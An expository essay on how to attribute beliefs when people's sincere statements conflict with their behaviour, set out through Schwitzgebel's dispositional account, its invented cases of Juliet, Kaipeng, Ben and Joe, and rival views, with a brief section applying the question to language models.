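# When sincere statements and behaviour disagree: how to grade attributions of belief

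## What belief is, and three people whose words and reactions diverge

Philosophers of mind use the word "belief" for the attitude a person has toward something they take to be the case. A belief can be trivial or unconsidered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person has only a few such beliefs in mind at any moment. What a person believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence like "the bridge is closed" expresses. A German sentence with the same meaning expresses the same proposition. Philosophers write P for whichever proposition is under discussion.

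People attribute beliefs to one another mostly to explain or predict what somebody will do, and they usually find out what a person believes by asking. An honest answer is normally good evidence, but it may not settle the matter. A person can assert P with full conviction whenever the subject comes up, yet choose, infer and feel much as someone would who thought P false. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes intellectualists, who hold that sincere assent is enough or nearly enough for belief, from pragmatists, who hold that a full believer must also act accordingly.

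### Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben

Three invented cases from an earlier paper, Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), make the problem concrete.

Juliet is a white American philosophy professor who maintains that all races are equally intelligent. She has read the research critically, finds the case for equality compelling, and has argued for it many times, coherently and with some passion. The view fits her generally liberal outlook. Yet when she looks over a new class on the first day, some students strike her as brighter than others, and the black students never do. An excellent essay from a black student surprises her more than one from a white or Asian student, although her black students write excellent essays just as often. The bias affects how she grades and steers discussion. On a hiring committee for an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced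 that a black applicant is clever, and she expects less wit from a cashier who is black. Juliet may know all this about herself and want to change. She sometimes tries to read a black student's comments generously, but nobody can stay that vigilant all day. Her generosity also sometimes becomes condescension, which suggests that she thinks less of the student's ability.

Kaipeng has been persuaded by reading the Stoics, an ancient school that taught that death is not bad. He repeatedly and sincerely judges that they are right, and he can recite arguments that he fully accepts as he goes through them. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, only partly from fear of pain. When a good person dies, he feels regret, and not only for the friends left behind. He also tries to delay his own death in ways that duty doesn't fully explain. He too may notice the mismatch and work on it, perhaps by meditating,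 with little result.

Ben reads an email announcing that the bridge on his way to work will be shut for a month. He realises at once that he must drive another way. The next morning he takes the old road and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same the day after. He is thirty, so age doesn't explain his forgetting. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and he persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning without considering that his new route passes the shop.

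A habit of turning left at a certain junction could explain the drive to the bridge, but not the mistake in planning errands. In all three cases, the contrary responses include inferences and judgements about particular things, such as an applicant, a death or an errand, as well as reflexes and moods. The cases are invented, so they don't show how many people resemble Juliet or Kaipeng. They let us specify the facts about a person as fully as we like, leaving open only what to say the person believes. Schwitzgebel says that all three are somewhere between believing and not believing.

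Most philosophers hold that whoever knows P also believes P, which complicates Ben's case. His wife might well say, "You know the bridge is closed," and Ben might answer that he forgot, which sounds like a denial that he knew. Schwitzgebel agrees with the wife, but takes the minority position that someone can know P without believing it. On his view, knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency, and Ben has the capacity without reliably having the tendency. Anyone who holds that knowing requires believing must say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed even as he drives toward it, or that his knowledge lapses on the road and returns when he sees the barrier.

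### Lying, changing one's mind, doubt and weakness of will

Juliet does not seem to be lying, though that is the simplest of the familiar descriptions that might be applied to these people. On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it false, and intends the other person to believe it true. Juliet does not intend to deceive anyone. She takes her statement to be true as she makes it, and she says the same to herself in private. But the definition depends on the word "believes", so a theorist who held that Juliet really believes black people to be less intelligent would apparently have to call her a liar whenever she tries to persuade an audience of racial equality. Hardly anyone would describe her that way, which is some reason to judge a speaker's honesty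 by what the speaker takes to be true at the time and means to convey.

The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom has proposed that in some such cases the person's degree of belief rises and falls with the setting, so that Juliet would be an egalitarian in debate and something else in front of a new class. Schwitzgebel objects that the two sides can appear at the same moment. Juliet might undervalue a black student's essay on the equality of the races as she grades it, while agreeing with its conclusion. The objection seems right about Juliet, but Ben is a harder case for it, as Schwitzgebel partly concedes. For a moment after Ben reads the email, all his tendencies may fit with the bridge being closed, and then they revert. This still differs from changing one's mind in the ordinary sense, since Ben meets no new evidence and reconsiders nothing.

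Low confidence would look different from Juliet's case. In *Half-Belief*, one of the Gifford Lectures, the philosopher H. H. Price describes someone who thinks, without being sure, that a reply to a letter will come by tomorrow's post. This mild confidence stays the same through the day unless the person learns something new, such as that the correspondent is ill with influenza. Such a person hedges when asked and prepares for either outcome. Juliet is as confident in argument as anyone could be, but her reactions only sometimes agree with what she argues.

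The most similar phenomenon is weakness of will, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes as free, intentional action against one's own better judgement. It quotes Donald Davidson's definition, in which the agent does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. J. L. Austin's example is a diner at a college high table who is served a frozen dessert cut into one segment per person and calmly takes two. The diner chooses to take the second segment, but Kaipeng does not choose to tremble, Juliet is not surprised by a good essay on purpose, and Ben does not knowingly take the worse of two routes.

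Still, the border between weakness of will and divided belief is not sharp. Schwitzgebel gives a first-person example of a father who says that family matters more than work, but who leaves early for the office, comes home late, and takes more pleasure in professional prestige than in his son's successes at school. The long hours could be plain weakness of will, but the pleasure is not an action, and it suggests that he values the two differently from how he says he does. Schwitzgebel thinks it can help to treat a case as one of divided belief when the "weak" responses occur in many settings and include inferences that rely on the disowned view.

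### Judging and believing

An occurrent judgement is a mental event of taking something to be true, whereas a belief is a standing condition. The difference is like that between salt dissolving in a glass of water and salt being soluble. Solubility is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, and salt has it even when sitting dry in a cupboard. Similarly, a person who thinks on Tuesday afternoon that plaid ties are hideous is making an occurrent judgement, but her belief that they are hideous continues through dinner and while she sleeps.

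Many philosophers call the event of judging that P "occurrent belief". On one common picture, the event is a stored belief that the mind has retrieved. Schwitzgebel's 2008 draft of *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* argues against the label, beginning with grammar. English speakers say that someone is running, or is guessing that New York may not exist in 200 years, but not that someone is believing it. People stop running when a workout ends, but they don't stop believing that New York is impermanent when the conversation moves on to lunch. The draft then compares belief with fragility. We do not call a breakage "occurrent fragility", because sturdy things also break. Likewise, a person might judge that P on a given occasion without having the standing belief that P.

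The grammatical evidence is only suggestive, as Schwitzgebel admits, and a philosopher who likes the phrase "occurrent belief" can keep it as a technical term for judgement. The comparison with fragility is more useful because it brings out an assumption that the phrase tends to hide, namely that judging something is enough for believing it. Juliet often judges that the races are equal in intelligence, but we need a further argument to conclude that she has the standing belief.

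### What makes a statement sincere

The word "sincere" can carry the same assumption. On the standard account, which Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, traces to John Searle among others, an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker believes what it expresses. Calling Juliet sincere in this sense implies that she believes in equality, and a critic who doubted her belief would have to start by calling her insincere. Either description would settle whether she believes in equality before anyone had looked at her conduct.

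In a footnote to the 2010 paper, Schwitzgebel suggests two other starting points. The first is that a sincere speaker judges that P, which leaves open whether the speaker also has the standing belief. The second is that some cluster of dispositions is enough for sincerity but would need additions to amount to belief. The footnote does not list the dispositions, but natural candidates would be readiness to repeat the claim in private and to defend it when challenged. Schwitzgebel adopts neither proposal and recommends using the everyday notion of sincerity without analysing it.

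People can misread their own minds, which is a reason to loosen the tie between sincerity and belief even apart from Juliet's case. Eriksson imagines Michael, who wrongly thinks he likes cherries and says "Cherries, yummy" when someone asks about his tastes. On the standard account he is not sincere, because he lacks the liking his words express, even though he is reporting his tastes as he understands them. Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, argue that counterexamples defeat the simple belief account and several rivals, including one on which an assertion is insincere when the speaker does not assent to it. A complete analysis may therefore be out of reach. For cases like Juliet's, it is enough to call a report sincere when the speaker makes it without intent to mislead and in line with what he or she judges true at that moment. This is close to Schwitzgebel's first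 suggestion, and it leaves open whether the speaker believes what he or she reports.

### Four accounts of belief

What would decide it depends partly on what belief is, and philosophers have four main accounts. Ben's bridge can serve for all of them.

- Dispositionalism: to believe that the bridge is closed is to be disposed to act and react as people who believe it characteristically do, for instance by saying so when asked, taking another road, and feeling surprised at the sight of cars crossing.
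- Functionalism: what makes a state the belief that the bridge is closed is its typical causes and effects. Reading a notice tends to produce it, and together with a wish to reach the office it tends to produce an intention to go another way.
- Representationalism: to believe that the bridge is closed is to have an internal representation with that content, available for use in reasoning and planning. Schwitzgebel, who favours dispositionalism, calls this probably the dominant view in recent academic philosophy.
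- Interpretationism: a person believes that the bridge is closed if attributing that belief, along with suitable desires, makes good sense of the person's behaviour to an observer. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are its best-known defenders.

These accounts overlap, and many representationalists are also functionalists. They differ most clearly over beings whose internal workings are unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like a normal human being. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist can credit Rudolfo with beliefs about tax deadlines based on that behaviour, but for a representationalist it also matters whether anything inside him represents the deadlines.

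### Language models

The question also arises in practice with language models, which are computer systems that developers first train to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, and then train further to act as assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks. A model might tell a user that a certain bridge is closed. If the user then asks it to plan a delivery route, the route may or may not cross that bridge, so an observer can compare what the model asserts with what it does, much as Ben's wife can with Ben. The new difficulty is that, while nobody doubts that Juliet makes judgements, a model trained on human writing might produce "the bridge is closed" because people tend to write that sentence in similar contexts. Before asking whether a model's sincere statements settle what it believes, we have to ask whether it judges anything true, and so whether its statements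 can be sincere at all.

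## The pattern of action, inference and feeling that marks a belief

Juliet's arguments, first impressions and hiring decisions conflict, so a description of what she believes has to take account of all of them. Dispositionalism does this most directly, because it treats believing something as being apt to say, do, infer and feel certain things. Gilbert Ryle gave an early version in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), using the example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. Such a person says so without hesitation, agrees with people who say the same, objects when others deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He is also apt to skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters.

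These responses have little in common as events. Ryle says they belong together because they hang on "a common propositional hook", meaning that a description of any of them would have to mention thin ice. A shudder counts if it comes from the thought of the ice giving way, but not if it comes from the cold. Ryle also points out that people call beliefs obstinate, wavering or passionate, words that suit habits and loyalties too.

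Philosophers usually read Ryle as a behaviourist who hopes to translate talk about the mind into talk about outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, points to remarks by Ryle that don't fit this reading, such as those on silent conversations with oneself and tunes running in one's head. Schwitzgebel's own account keeps the skater's mixture of responses and makes conscious experience central to it.

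### Dispositions and stereotypes

An object O has a disposition when it will, or probably will, enter state S if condition C holds. C's coming about is the trigger, and O's entering S is the manifestation. Carlos, for example, is disposed today to get angry if his car doesn't start. The car's failure would be the trigger and his anger the manifestation. He has this disposition even if the car starts every time, just as salt is soluble even while it is dry.

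Everyday words for dispositions, such as "fragile", usually don't mention the trigger (a blow) or the result (breakage). Philosophers disagree about whether we can always identify these, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions, but Schwitzgebel's account does not depend on settling this. His later paper, *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), treats a disposition as a generalisation about what would happen across a range of normal conditions, so a single failure need not refute it.

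The other ingredient is a stereotype, the cluster of properties that people tend to associate with a thing or kind of thing. The term doesn't imply prejudice here. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes and four legs, though a white or three-legged tiger is still a tiger. A stereotype can also contain mistakes, for example if people associated tigers with African jungles.

When the properties in the cluster are dispositions, the cluster is a dispositional stereotype. The stereotype for being hot-tempered includes responding angrily to small provocations, cooling off slowly after a quarrel, and quickly feeling frustrated when thwarted. Someone who fits this pattern well enough is hot-tempered, and it would be odd to ask whether they also really had a hot temper. Schwitzgebel claims that believing works the same way. Each proposition P has a cluster of dispositions typical of people who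 believe it, which Schwitzgebel also calls a dispositional profile in the blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022). To believe P is to match that profile to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects.

### Beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel's main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. The table lists part of that belief's profile, with a typical trigger for each response.

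| Trigger | Manifestation | Kind of disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks whether there is any beer | Saying that there is | Behavioural |
| Wanting a beer | Going to the fridge | Behavioural |
| A thirsty guest arrives | Offering a beer | Behavioural |
| Thinking about what is in the house | Concluding that there is beer in the house | Cognitive |
| Wondering what to drink | Saying silently, "There's beer in my fridge" | Phenomenal |
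| Opening the fridge and finding no beer | Feeling surprised | Phenomenal |
| The beer seems to have run out | Searching anxiously through the fridge | Mixed |

Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to speak and act. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter mental states that we can't describe fully in terms of conscious experience, for instance by drawing a conclusion, forming an intention or acquiring a new desire. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have particular conscious experiences. An anxious search combines movement, feeling and thought, and Schwitzgebel doubts that we can always divide such a response into parts.

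"Phenomenal" is easy to confuse with "affective", which means relating to emotion. Surprise at the empty fridge is both, since it is an emotional reaction that the person consciously feels. The silent sentence and a mental picture of bottles on a shelf are phenomenal, but they need not involve any emotion. A visible start or a trembling hand is part of an emotional reaction, but it is behaviour, and an onlooker can see it without knowing what the person feels. Kaipeng's trembling on the battlefield and his regret at a friend's death are both affective responses, but only the regret is itself a conscious experience.

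Emotional responses also depend heavily on what a person wants. Anyone who expects to find beer in the fridge will tend to be surprised if there is none, but only someone who hoped to drink the beer will be disappointed. Schwitzgebel grants that a person who had counted on P and feels no disappointment on learning that P is false has reacted untypically but has not reasoned badly. A missing emotion is therefore often weaker evidence against a belief than a failure to draw an obvious conclusion. An unwanted emotion, such as fear on a glass floor that one knows to be safe, raises separate difficulties.

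Including inner dispositions helps the account avoid objections that troubled behaviourism. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", people who feel pain but show almost none of the usual signs of it. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are incapable of acting on them. A theory that counted only behaviour would have to deny that the super-spartans feel pain and that the weather watchers have beliefs and desires. On Schwitzgebel's account, the weather watchers can have beliefs because they still have the experiences and draw the inferences typical of believers, and their incapacity explains why they don't act. Whether something with the behaviour but no experiences could believe anything is a separate question.

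Roderick Chisholm raised a different problem for behaviourism. Geronimo may believe that his aunt will reach the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes, but he is disposed to go there only if he wants to meet her and has a roughly correct idea of how to get there. To say what the belief disposes him to do, we have to mention his other beliefs and desires. That would make the definition circular if it were meant to explain beliefs entirely in other terms. Schwitzgebel wants only to say when it is right to attribute a particular belief to a particular person, so we can take for granted that Geronimo wants to meet his aunt.

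### How close the match has to be

Someone with every disposition in the profile believes that there is beer in the fridge, and someone with none of them does not. Schwitzgebel proposes that, between these extremes, a belief attribution is more apt the more of the dispositions the person has and the more central those are to the profile. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The rule doesn't provide a score, because nobody has assigned weights to the dispositions, and a person can have a disposition to a greater or lesser degree.

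A belief's central dispositions are those that most people would readily connect with it. In Schwitzgebel's example, the belief that there are eight planets and the belief that the number of planets is one less than nine have almost the same profile. People with either belief would look for the missing planet on a chart that showed seven. But saying "the number of planets is one less than nine" is central to the second profile and at best marginal to the first.

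What is central also varies with the kind of belief. For most beliefs, sincerely asserting P is near the centre. But a man who believes he is God's gift to women may never say so, even to himself. He shows it by taking his attractiveness for granted, expecting women to welcome his advances, and explaining away or quickly forgetting their refusals. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) object that Schwitzgebel states such differences without explaining why a belief has the profile it has. The objection is fair, because Ryle's hook explains why a wary step and a warning both belong to the belief about the ice, but not why one response should count for more than another.

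Two observers may also agree on all of Juliet's dispositions but disagree about what she believes, because they have different views of what is typical of a believer. Schwitzgebel accepts this relativism but calls it superficial, since the observers differ only in the shorthand they use for the same facts. In a doctoral thesis, Owens (2014) objects to having a separate stereotype for each belief, and holds that talk about mental states describes a person's dispositions as a whole. This fits the way one belief depends on others, as Geronimo's does. But anyone who wants to know what Juliet thinks about race and intelligence still has to decide which of her dispositions are relevant.

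### Why a feeling of assent is not enough

Schwitzgebel denies that any single disposition is sufficient for believing P, even the disposition to feel assent when one says P to oneself, which is presumably the strongest candidate. His reason is that people sometimes assent to words they don't really understand and sometimes deceive themselves. A student might repeat a sentence from Kant with a feeling of approval but little idea of what it means.

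Neither example is likely to persuade someone who thinks that felt assent settles what a person believes. They can reply that the student assents to a sentence without grasping the proposition. Self-deceived people do understand their words, but philosophers disagree about what they believe, and some, including Alfred Mele, hold that they believe what they claim to.

Schwitzgebel's 2012 paper has a better example, a variant of Juliet's case in which her professed view is about beauty. She is watching two children on a beach, one black and one white, and thinks that black skin is more beautiful than white. As far as she can tell, she means it. But in most comparisons between otherwise similar people, she would find the white person more beautiful, and if her husband asked her at that moment whether black skin was generally more beautiful, she would sincerely say no. Perhaps the black child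 has a more symmetrical face, and she has mistaken the reason for her reaction. Schwitzgebel calls her thought a "wraith" of a judgement because it feels like a judgement but has almost none of the accompanying dispositions.

This Juliet understands her words, and the story doesn't require her to be deceiving herself. Her answer to her husband matters most because it is also a sincere assertion, so anyone who identifies belief with felt assent has to say which of the two assents counts. The obvious way to choose is by which claim she would stand by in more situations, but that choice already depends on her wider dispositions.

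### Joe hides his beer

People who plainly believe something often fail to respond in the typical way. Joe, for example, believes there is beer in his fridge, but he doesn't offer any to a thirsty guest and may even deny having it, because he wants to keep it for himself. We wouldn't conclude that he is unsure what is in his fridge. The dispositions in a profile hold only other things being equal, and Joe's stinginess means they are not.

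Schwitzgebel describes this in terms of unstated conditions. Joe is disposed to say yes when someone asks about the beer, provided he hears the question, understands the language, can physically answer, and hasn't decided to lie. When one of these conditions fails, Joe has an excuse, and his failure to say yes doesn't count against the belief at all. The same is true if he has blacked out or if speaking would set off a bomb.

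Other circumstances excuse him only partly. Suppose Joe knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but thinks Budweiser is not a type of beer. He would fetch a bottle for a guest who asked for Budweiser and send away one who asked for beer, and it is hard to say whether he believes there is beer in the fridge. Distraction and poor reasoning can also partly excuse him. But if Joe denies having beer when he is not lying, has understood the question and is under no pressure, he has no excuse, and the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

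It is easier to explain why someone with a belief doesn't act as expected than why they don't have the expected experiences. A threat can stop Joe from speaking, but it is hard to think of anything that would stop him from feeling surprised at an empty fridge if he was fully convinced that it contained beer. This is a difficulty for observers, who can't see the experiences whose absence is hardest to explain away.

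The examples suggest testing whether a deviation from the profile stays within a narrow range of circumstances or leads us to expect others elsewhere. Stingy Joe deviates only in front of his guest. He still thinks to himself that there is beer in the fridge, and he will go and get one as soon as the guest leaves. The Joe who sincerely denies having beer fails to match the profile more widely, since he will probably also buy more on the way home and be surprised to find beer already there.

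A narrow exception can still occur often. If Joe lived with a thirsty housemate, he might conceal his beer almost every time the subject came up. Schwitzgebel similarly allows that someone might be disposed to interpret colleagues' remarks charitably but usually fail to, for instance because of foul moods. The test is therefore what would happen without the interfering factor, and counting actual failures won't show that.

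Schwitzgebel puts forward this idea of containment but doubts, in the 2002 paper, that it adds an independent rule. When we say that rivers erode the outer bank at a bend, other things being equal, we allow for exceptions, such as a frozen river, that leave the generalisation broadly intact. A rule that excuses a deviation when it leaves the rest of the profile intact only spells out what "other things being equal" already meant. We must still judge how widely the pattern is likely to fail and how much those failures would matter. For this, Schwitzgebel relies on practised judgement, as scientists do when they decide which exceptions to a law are harmless.

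The test still helps show what to look at next. Juliet's surprise at one good essay might be a passing lapse, but she also underrates black applicants and expects less wit from a black cashier, so the lapse is not limited to essays. Ben's case is less clear. Absent-mindedness partly excuses his taking the old road, but his forgetfulness also affects his timing and errands.

### Unfinished lists and unlimited excuses

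Nobody could write out the whole profile for any belief, because the special cases are endless. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous will normally refuse to wear them but might put them on to repel an unwanted suitor, as Schwitzgebel observes in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. If believing is matching a profile, it may seem that we could never know what a person has to match.

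The reply is that recognising a pattern doesn't require a complete list. We can't list everything a clever person is disposed to do either, but we can still identify clever people. Competent speakers can also extend a profile to a belief that nobody has considered before. Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard. We can easily predict that someone who believed this would be reluctant to bowl with it. We use the same ability when we see at once why wearing the dungarees fits the belief in that situation. The reply works for ordinary cases, where people agree about what is typical. It helps less in disputed cases, where people may disagree about which responses belong in the profile.

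A more serious worry is that excuses could protect any attribution. Someone defending Juliet could say that she fully believes in equality, and that each biased response comes from an upbringing that interferes with her belief, much as the bomb interferes with Joe's speech. If every failure to match the profile can be excused, then saying that someone believes P rules nothing out.

Schwitzgebel's account limits this strategy. An excuse has to name something that explains the missing response and is compatible with having the disposition. It also implies how the person will behave when that factor is absent. If Joe's stinginess is the explanation, he should behave like any other believer when nobody is there to ask for a beer. Juliet's defender can't make a similar prediction about ordinary days in the classroom, when Juliet still underrates her black students. Juliet's bias also consists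 largely of expectations about how intelligent people are, which is the subject of the belief in question, whereas Joe's stinginess is about sharing his beer and implies nothing about whether he has any.

This makes the blanket excuse implausible but doesn't refute it. The defender could insist that Juliet's biased expectations, however widespread, are a foreign influence on her mind, and that only her considered judgement is really hers. To answer that, we would need a reason to give her expectations as much weight as her judgements, and the idea of an excuse doesn't provide one.

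### Whether a belief can cause an action

Joe goes to the fridge because he believes there is beer in it. If having this belief is partly a matter of being disposed to go to the fridge, we may seem to be saying only that he goes because he tends to.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who are representationalists, develop this into an argument against dispositionalism. Fragility alone doesn't break a glass, because something has to hit it. Likewise, they argue, a disposition can't produce behaviour without a mental event, such as the activation of a mental representation. A dispositionalist might answer that the real cause is the disposition's categorical basis, the underlying structure that produces it, such as the structure that makes glass fragile. They then ask what the basis of a belief is. If it is neural, they see no single kind of brain state that all believers in P share, and a miscellaneous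 list of brain states would not explain why believers behave so predictably. If it is psychological, the available candidates are mental representations, and the dispositionalist has conceded the main point. Denying that beliefs cause anything doesn't avoid the problem either, because inference seems to be a process in which some beliefs cause others.

Dispositions are defined partly by their triggers, so the need for a trigger is not a problem in itself, and Joe's wanting a beer can serve as one. It is harder to say what the standing disposition contributes. Schwitzgebel replies that "because" can introduce a disposition, as in "the glass broke because it was fragile". That statement is informative, since it implies that a tougher glass might have survived the same blow. Similarly, citing Joe's belief implies that he was not just going to fetch the milk, and that he would have stayed in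 his chair if he had thought the beer was finished.

Dispositionalists disagree about whether this kind of explanation is causal. Schwitzgebel leaves the question open, but holds that if a vase's fragility causes it to break, then a belief causes the believer to assert it. Schwitzgebel is also willing to identify each person's belief with whatever structure underlies that person's dispositions at the time. Believers would then not need to share a kind of brain state, though this leaves unexplained why such different structures produce such similar behaviour. McKitrick (2005), in *Are dispositions causally relevant?*, concludes that dispositions are causally relevant on the accounts of causal relevance that are most plausible for independent reasons. Bantegnie, in *Dispositionalism and Realism*, argues instead that an action that manifests a belief is part of what believing consists in, so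 the belief does not cause it. Bantegnie adds that "because" is often non-causal, as when we say that 7 is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it. Even if dispositions are not causes, knowing that sugar is soluble lets us predict what it will do in water.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that knowing someone to be conscientious can help us understand why that person has no credit card debt and predict that the sink won't stay full of dirty dishes. But they deny that the trait is part of the mechanism that produces the person's behaviour, and they think a theory of belief should describe such a mechanism. So both sides allow that dispositions can explain and predict, but they disagree about what else a theory of belief has to do. In Schwitzgebel's view, we want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees so that we can choose her a birthday present and guess what she privately thinks of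 a boyfriend who wears them. We can do both if we know her dispositions, whatever mechanism lies behind them.

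## Vagueness, confidence and degrees of believing

Juliet has many of the dispositions typical of someone who believes that all races are equally intelligent, but she lacks many others, and nothing seems to excuse the gaps. Schwitzgebel describes her as in-between believing. She matches the profile only in part, so neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't believe it" is quite right. This description rests on a general argument that "believes" is vague, like "tall" and "heap".

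### The argument that "believes" is vague

The argument runs as follows.

1. Believing P involves a wide range of dispositions.
2. Some failures to respond as a believer would have an excuse, but others do not.
3. So some people have only part of the profile for P.
4. No sharp line divides people who have enough of the profile from people who have too little.
5. So "believes P" is vague.

Ryle's skater, who warns others, shudders and draws conclusions, shows how wide the range of dispositions can be. Some philosophers speak instead of a single, very broad disposition. Ruth Marcus, for example, holds that to believe P is to be disposed to act as if P were the case. The argument works equally well on that view, because a person can act as if P in some respects and not in others.

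We have to reject some excuses, or an attribution of belief would rule nothing out. Schwitzgebel suggests, roughly, that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. It would be little use, for example, to say that Juliet treats black people as her intellectual equals except when she teaches, hires or talks to them.

Once some failures count, some people will probably have a good part of a profile but not all of it. Ordinary forgetting suggests that this happens. In the 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the telephone number of an old apartment in Berkeley. At first he recalled it easily, then with effort, and by the time of writing only with a prompt. Later he might still recognise it on a list, and eventually he would forget it completely. It is hard to name a day on which his belief about the number would end.

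The argument shows that in-between cases are possible, but not that Juliet is one. Whether she is depends on the details of her story, particularly how far her contrary responses extend.

Schwitzgebel compares Juliet with a computer that is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. If his son wants to play games on a plane, he can call the computer stable. If a friend wants to print dissertation chapters, it is better to say that it isn't. A careful general description would give neither answer and explain when the computer crashes. Similarly, Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, so calling her honest is accurate enough for some purposes but not for others. If we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in racial equality. If one black student is advising another about taking her class, it seems fair to say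 that she doesn't.

These comparisons are limited because being stable or honest only in some conditions involves no confusion. Schwitzgebel observes that people with divided beliefs, by contrast, often seem confused and would lose many of their inconsistencies if they reasoned things through. Calling someone an in-between believer describes their state without implying that nothing is wrong with it.

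### Partial cases on other accounts of belief

Replacing dispositionalism with functionalism or interpretationism doesn't avoid this vagueness. Functionalism identifies a belief by its typical causes and effects, and a state can have some of these without the rest. For example, reading the email leads Ben to tell his wife the right thing but not to take the correct route. Under interpretationism, attributing a belief can make good sense of some of a person's behaviour and poor sense of the rest.

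Representationalism can allow for degrees of believing. Most representationalists think that a representation counts as a belief partly because of how the mind uses it, and the mind may use it in only some of the relevant ways. The view can seem less accommodating because its defenders often speak of a "belief box" in the mind, and a sentence is either in a box or not. Schwitzgebel regards this as a misleading feature of the metaphor.

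Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defend representationalism against Schwitzgebel but agree with him that there is not always a yes-or-no answer to whether someone believes something. They distinguish storing information from having access to it, and apply this to Schwitzgebel's example of Konstantin, a college neighbour whose name fades from memory over several decades. According to Moore and Botterill, the name is still stored as long as a prompt can bring it back, but fewer and fewer situations give access to it. A representation might guide someone daily or once in a lifetime, and it might influence all of their thinking or a single subsystem. Moore and Botterill see no need for a rule about where on these scales a person "really believes". They still think their account explains more than Schwitzgebel's, since it offers different mechanisms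 for Konstantin's fading name and for Juliet's bias.

Moore and Botterill also distinguish this vagueness from vagueness in the proposition believed. Someone who feels a few drops of water may hesitate over whether it is raining because it is unclear what counts as "raining". In Juliet's case, the proposition is clear enough, but her relation to it is not. Keefe (2026), in *Vague beliefs and reasoning*, makes the same distinction and argues that vagueness in believing is pervasive and takes very different forms.

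Archer (2018), in *Why 'believes' is not a vague predicate*, argues that the conclusion is false and offers a different picture of belief, starting from a case that others treat as a central example of vagueness. Anyone who denies the conclusion has to reject a step of the argument, and the easiest to reject is probably the claim that believing involves a wide range of dispositions. If belief were only settled conviction, for example, Juliet's behaviour in class would be evidence about other parts of her mind and wouldn't make her belief partial.

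### Confidence, match and stability

"Degree of belief" usually means credence, a person's confidence in a proposition on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey founded the subjective theory of probability. De Finetti measured credence by the bets a person regards as fair. If your credence that it will rain is 0.7, you should think 70 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Ramsey understood credence more broadly, as the extent to which we are prepared to act on a belief. He denied that it is the strength of a feeling, because people feel little about the things they take most for granted.

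Credence differs from degree of match, which is how much of the profile for P a person has. Lower confidence does reduce the match. If Joe is only fairly confident that there is beer in his fridge, he will offer to check before he promises his guest a bottle, and an empty shelf will surprise him less. But a person can also match a profile poorly without being unsure. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet when talking about a male anarchist, she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine. Another example is Geraldine, who sincerely denies to friends that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but sees through his denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. A credence of 0.6 would misdescribe both women, because each is quite confident in some situations and ready to rely on the opposite in others.

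Stability is a separate measure of how much a person's credence or match stays the same over time and across settings. One person may have a credence of 0.5 all week, while another alternates daily between 0.9 and 0.1. Their averages are the same, but they will behave differently on any given day.

An example with invented scores shows why degree of match is hard to express as a single figure. Suppose Ana and Tom have both read that the bridge is closed, and we could score each of them from 0 to 1 on three parts of the profile. A score of 0.9 means the person responds as a believer would on nine out of ten suitable occasions, not counting those when they have an excuse.

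| Part of the profile | Example of a response | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Taking the other road to work | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cognition | Allowing for the longer journey when making plans | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Affect | Feeling surprised when a friend mentions driving across the bridge | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Tomorrow morning Ana will probably take the right road, and Tom will probably drive up to the barrier. If a friend mentions crossing the bridge last night, Tom will probably be startled and Ana probably won't. We couldn't predict any of this from their shared average of 0.5. That average also depends on weighting the three parts equally. If behaviour counted for 60 per cent and the others for 20 per cent each, Ana would score 0.66 and Tom 0.34, and the idea of a profile doesn't determine which weights to use.

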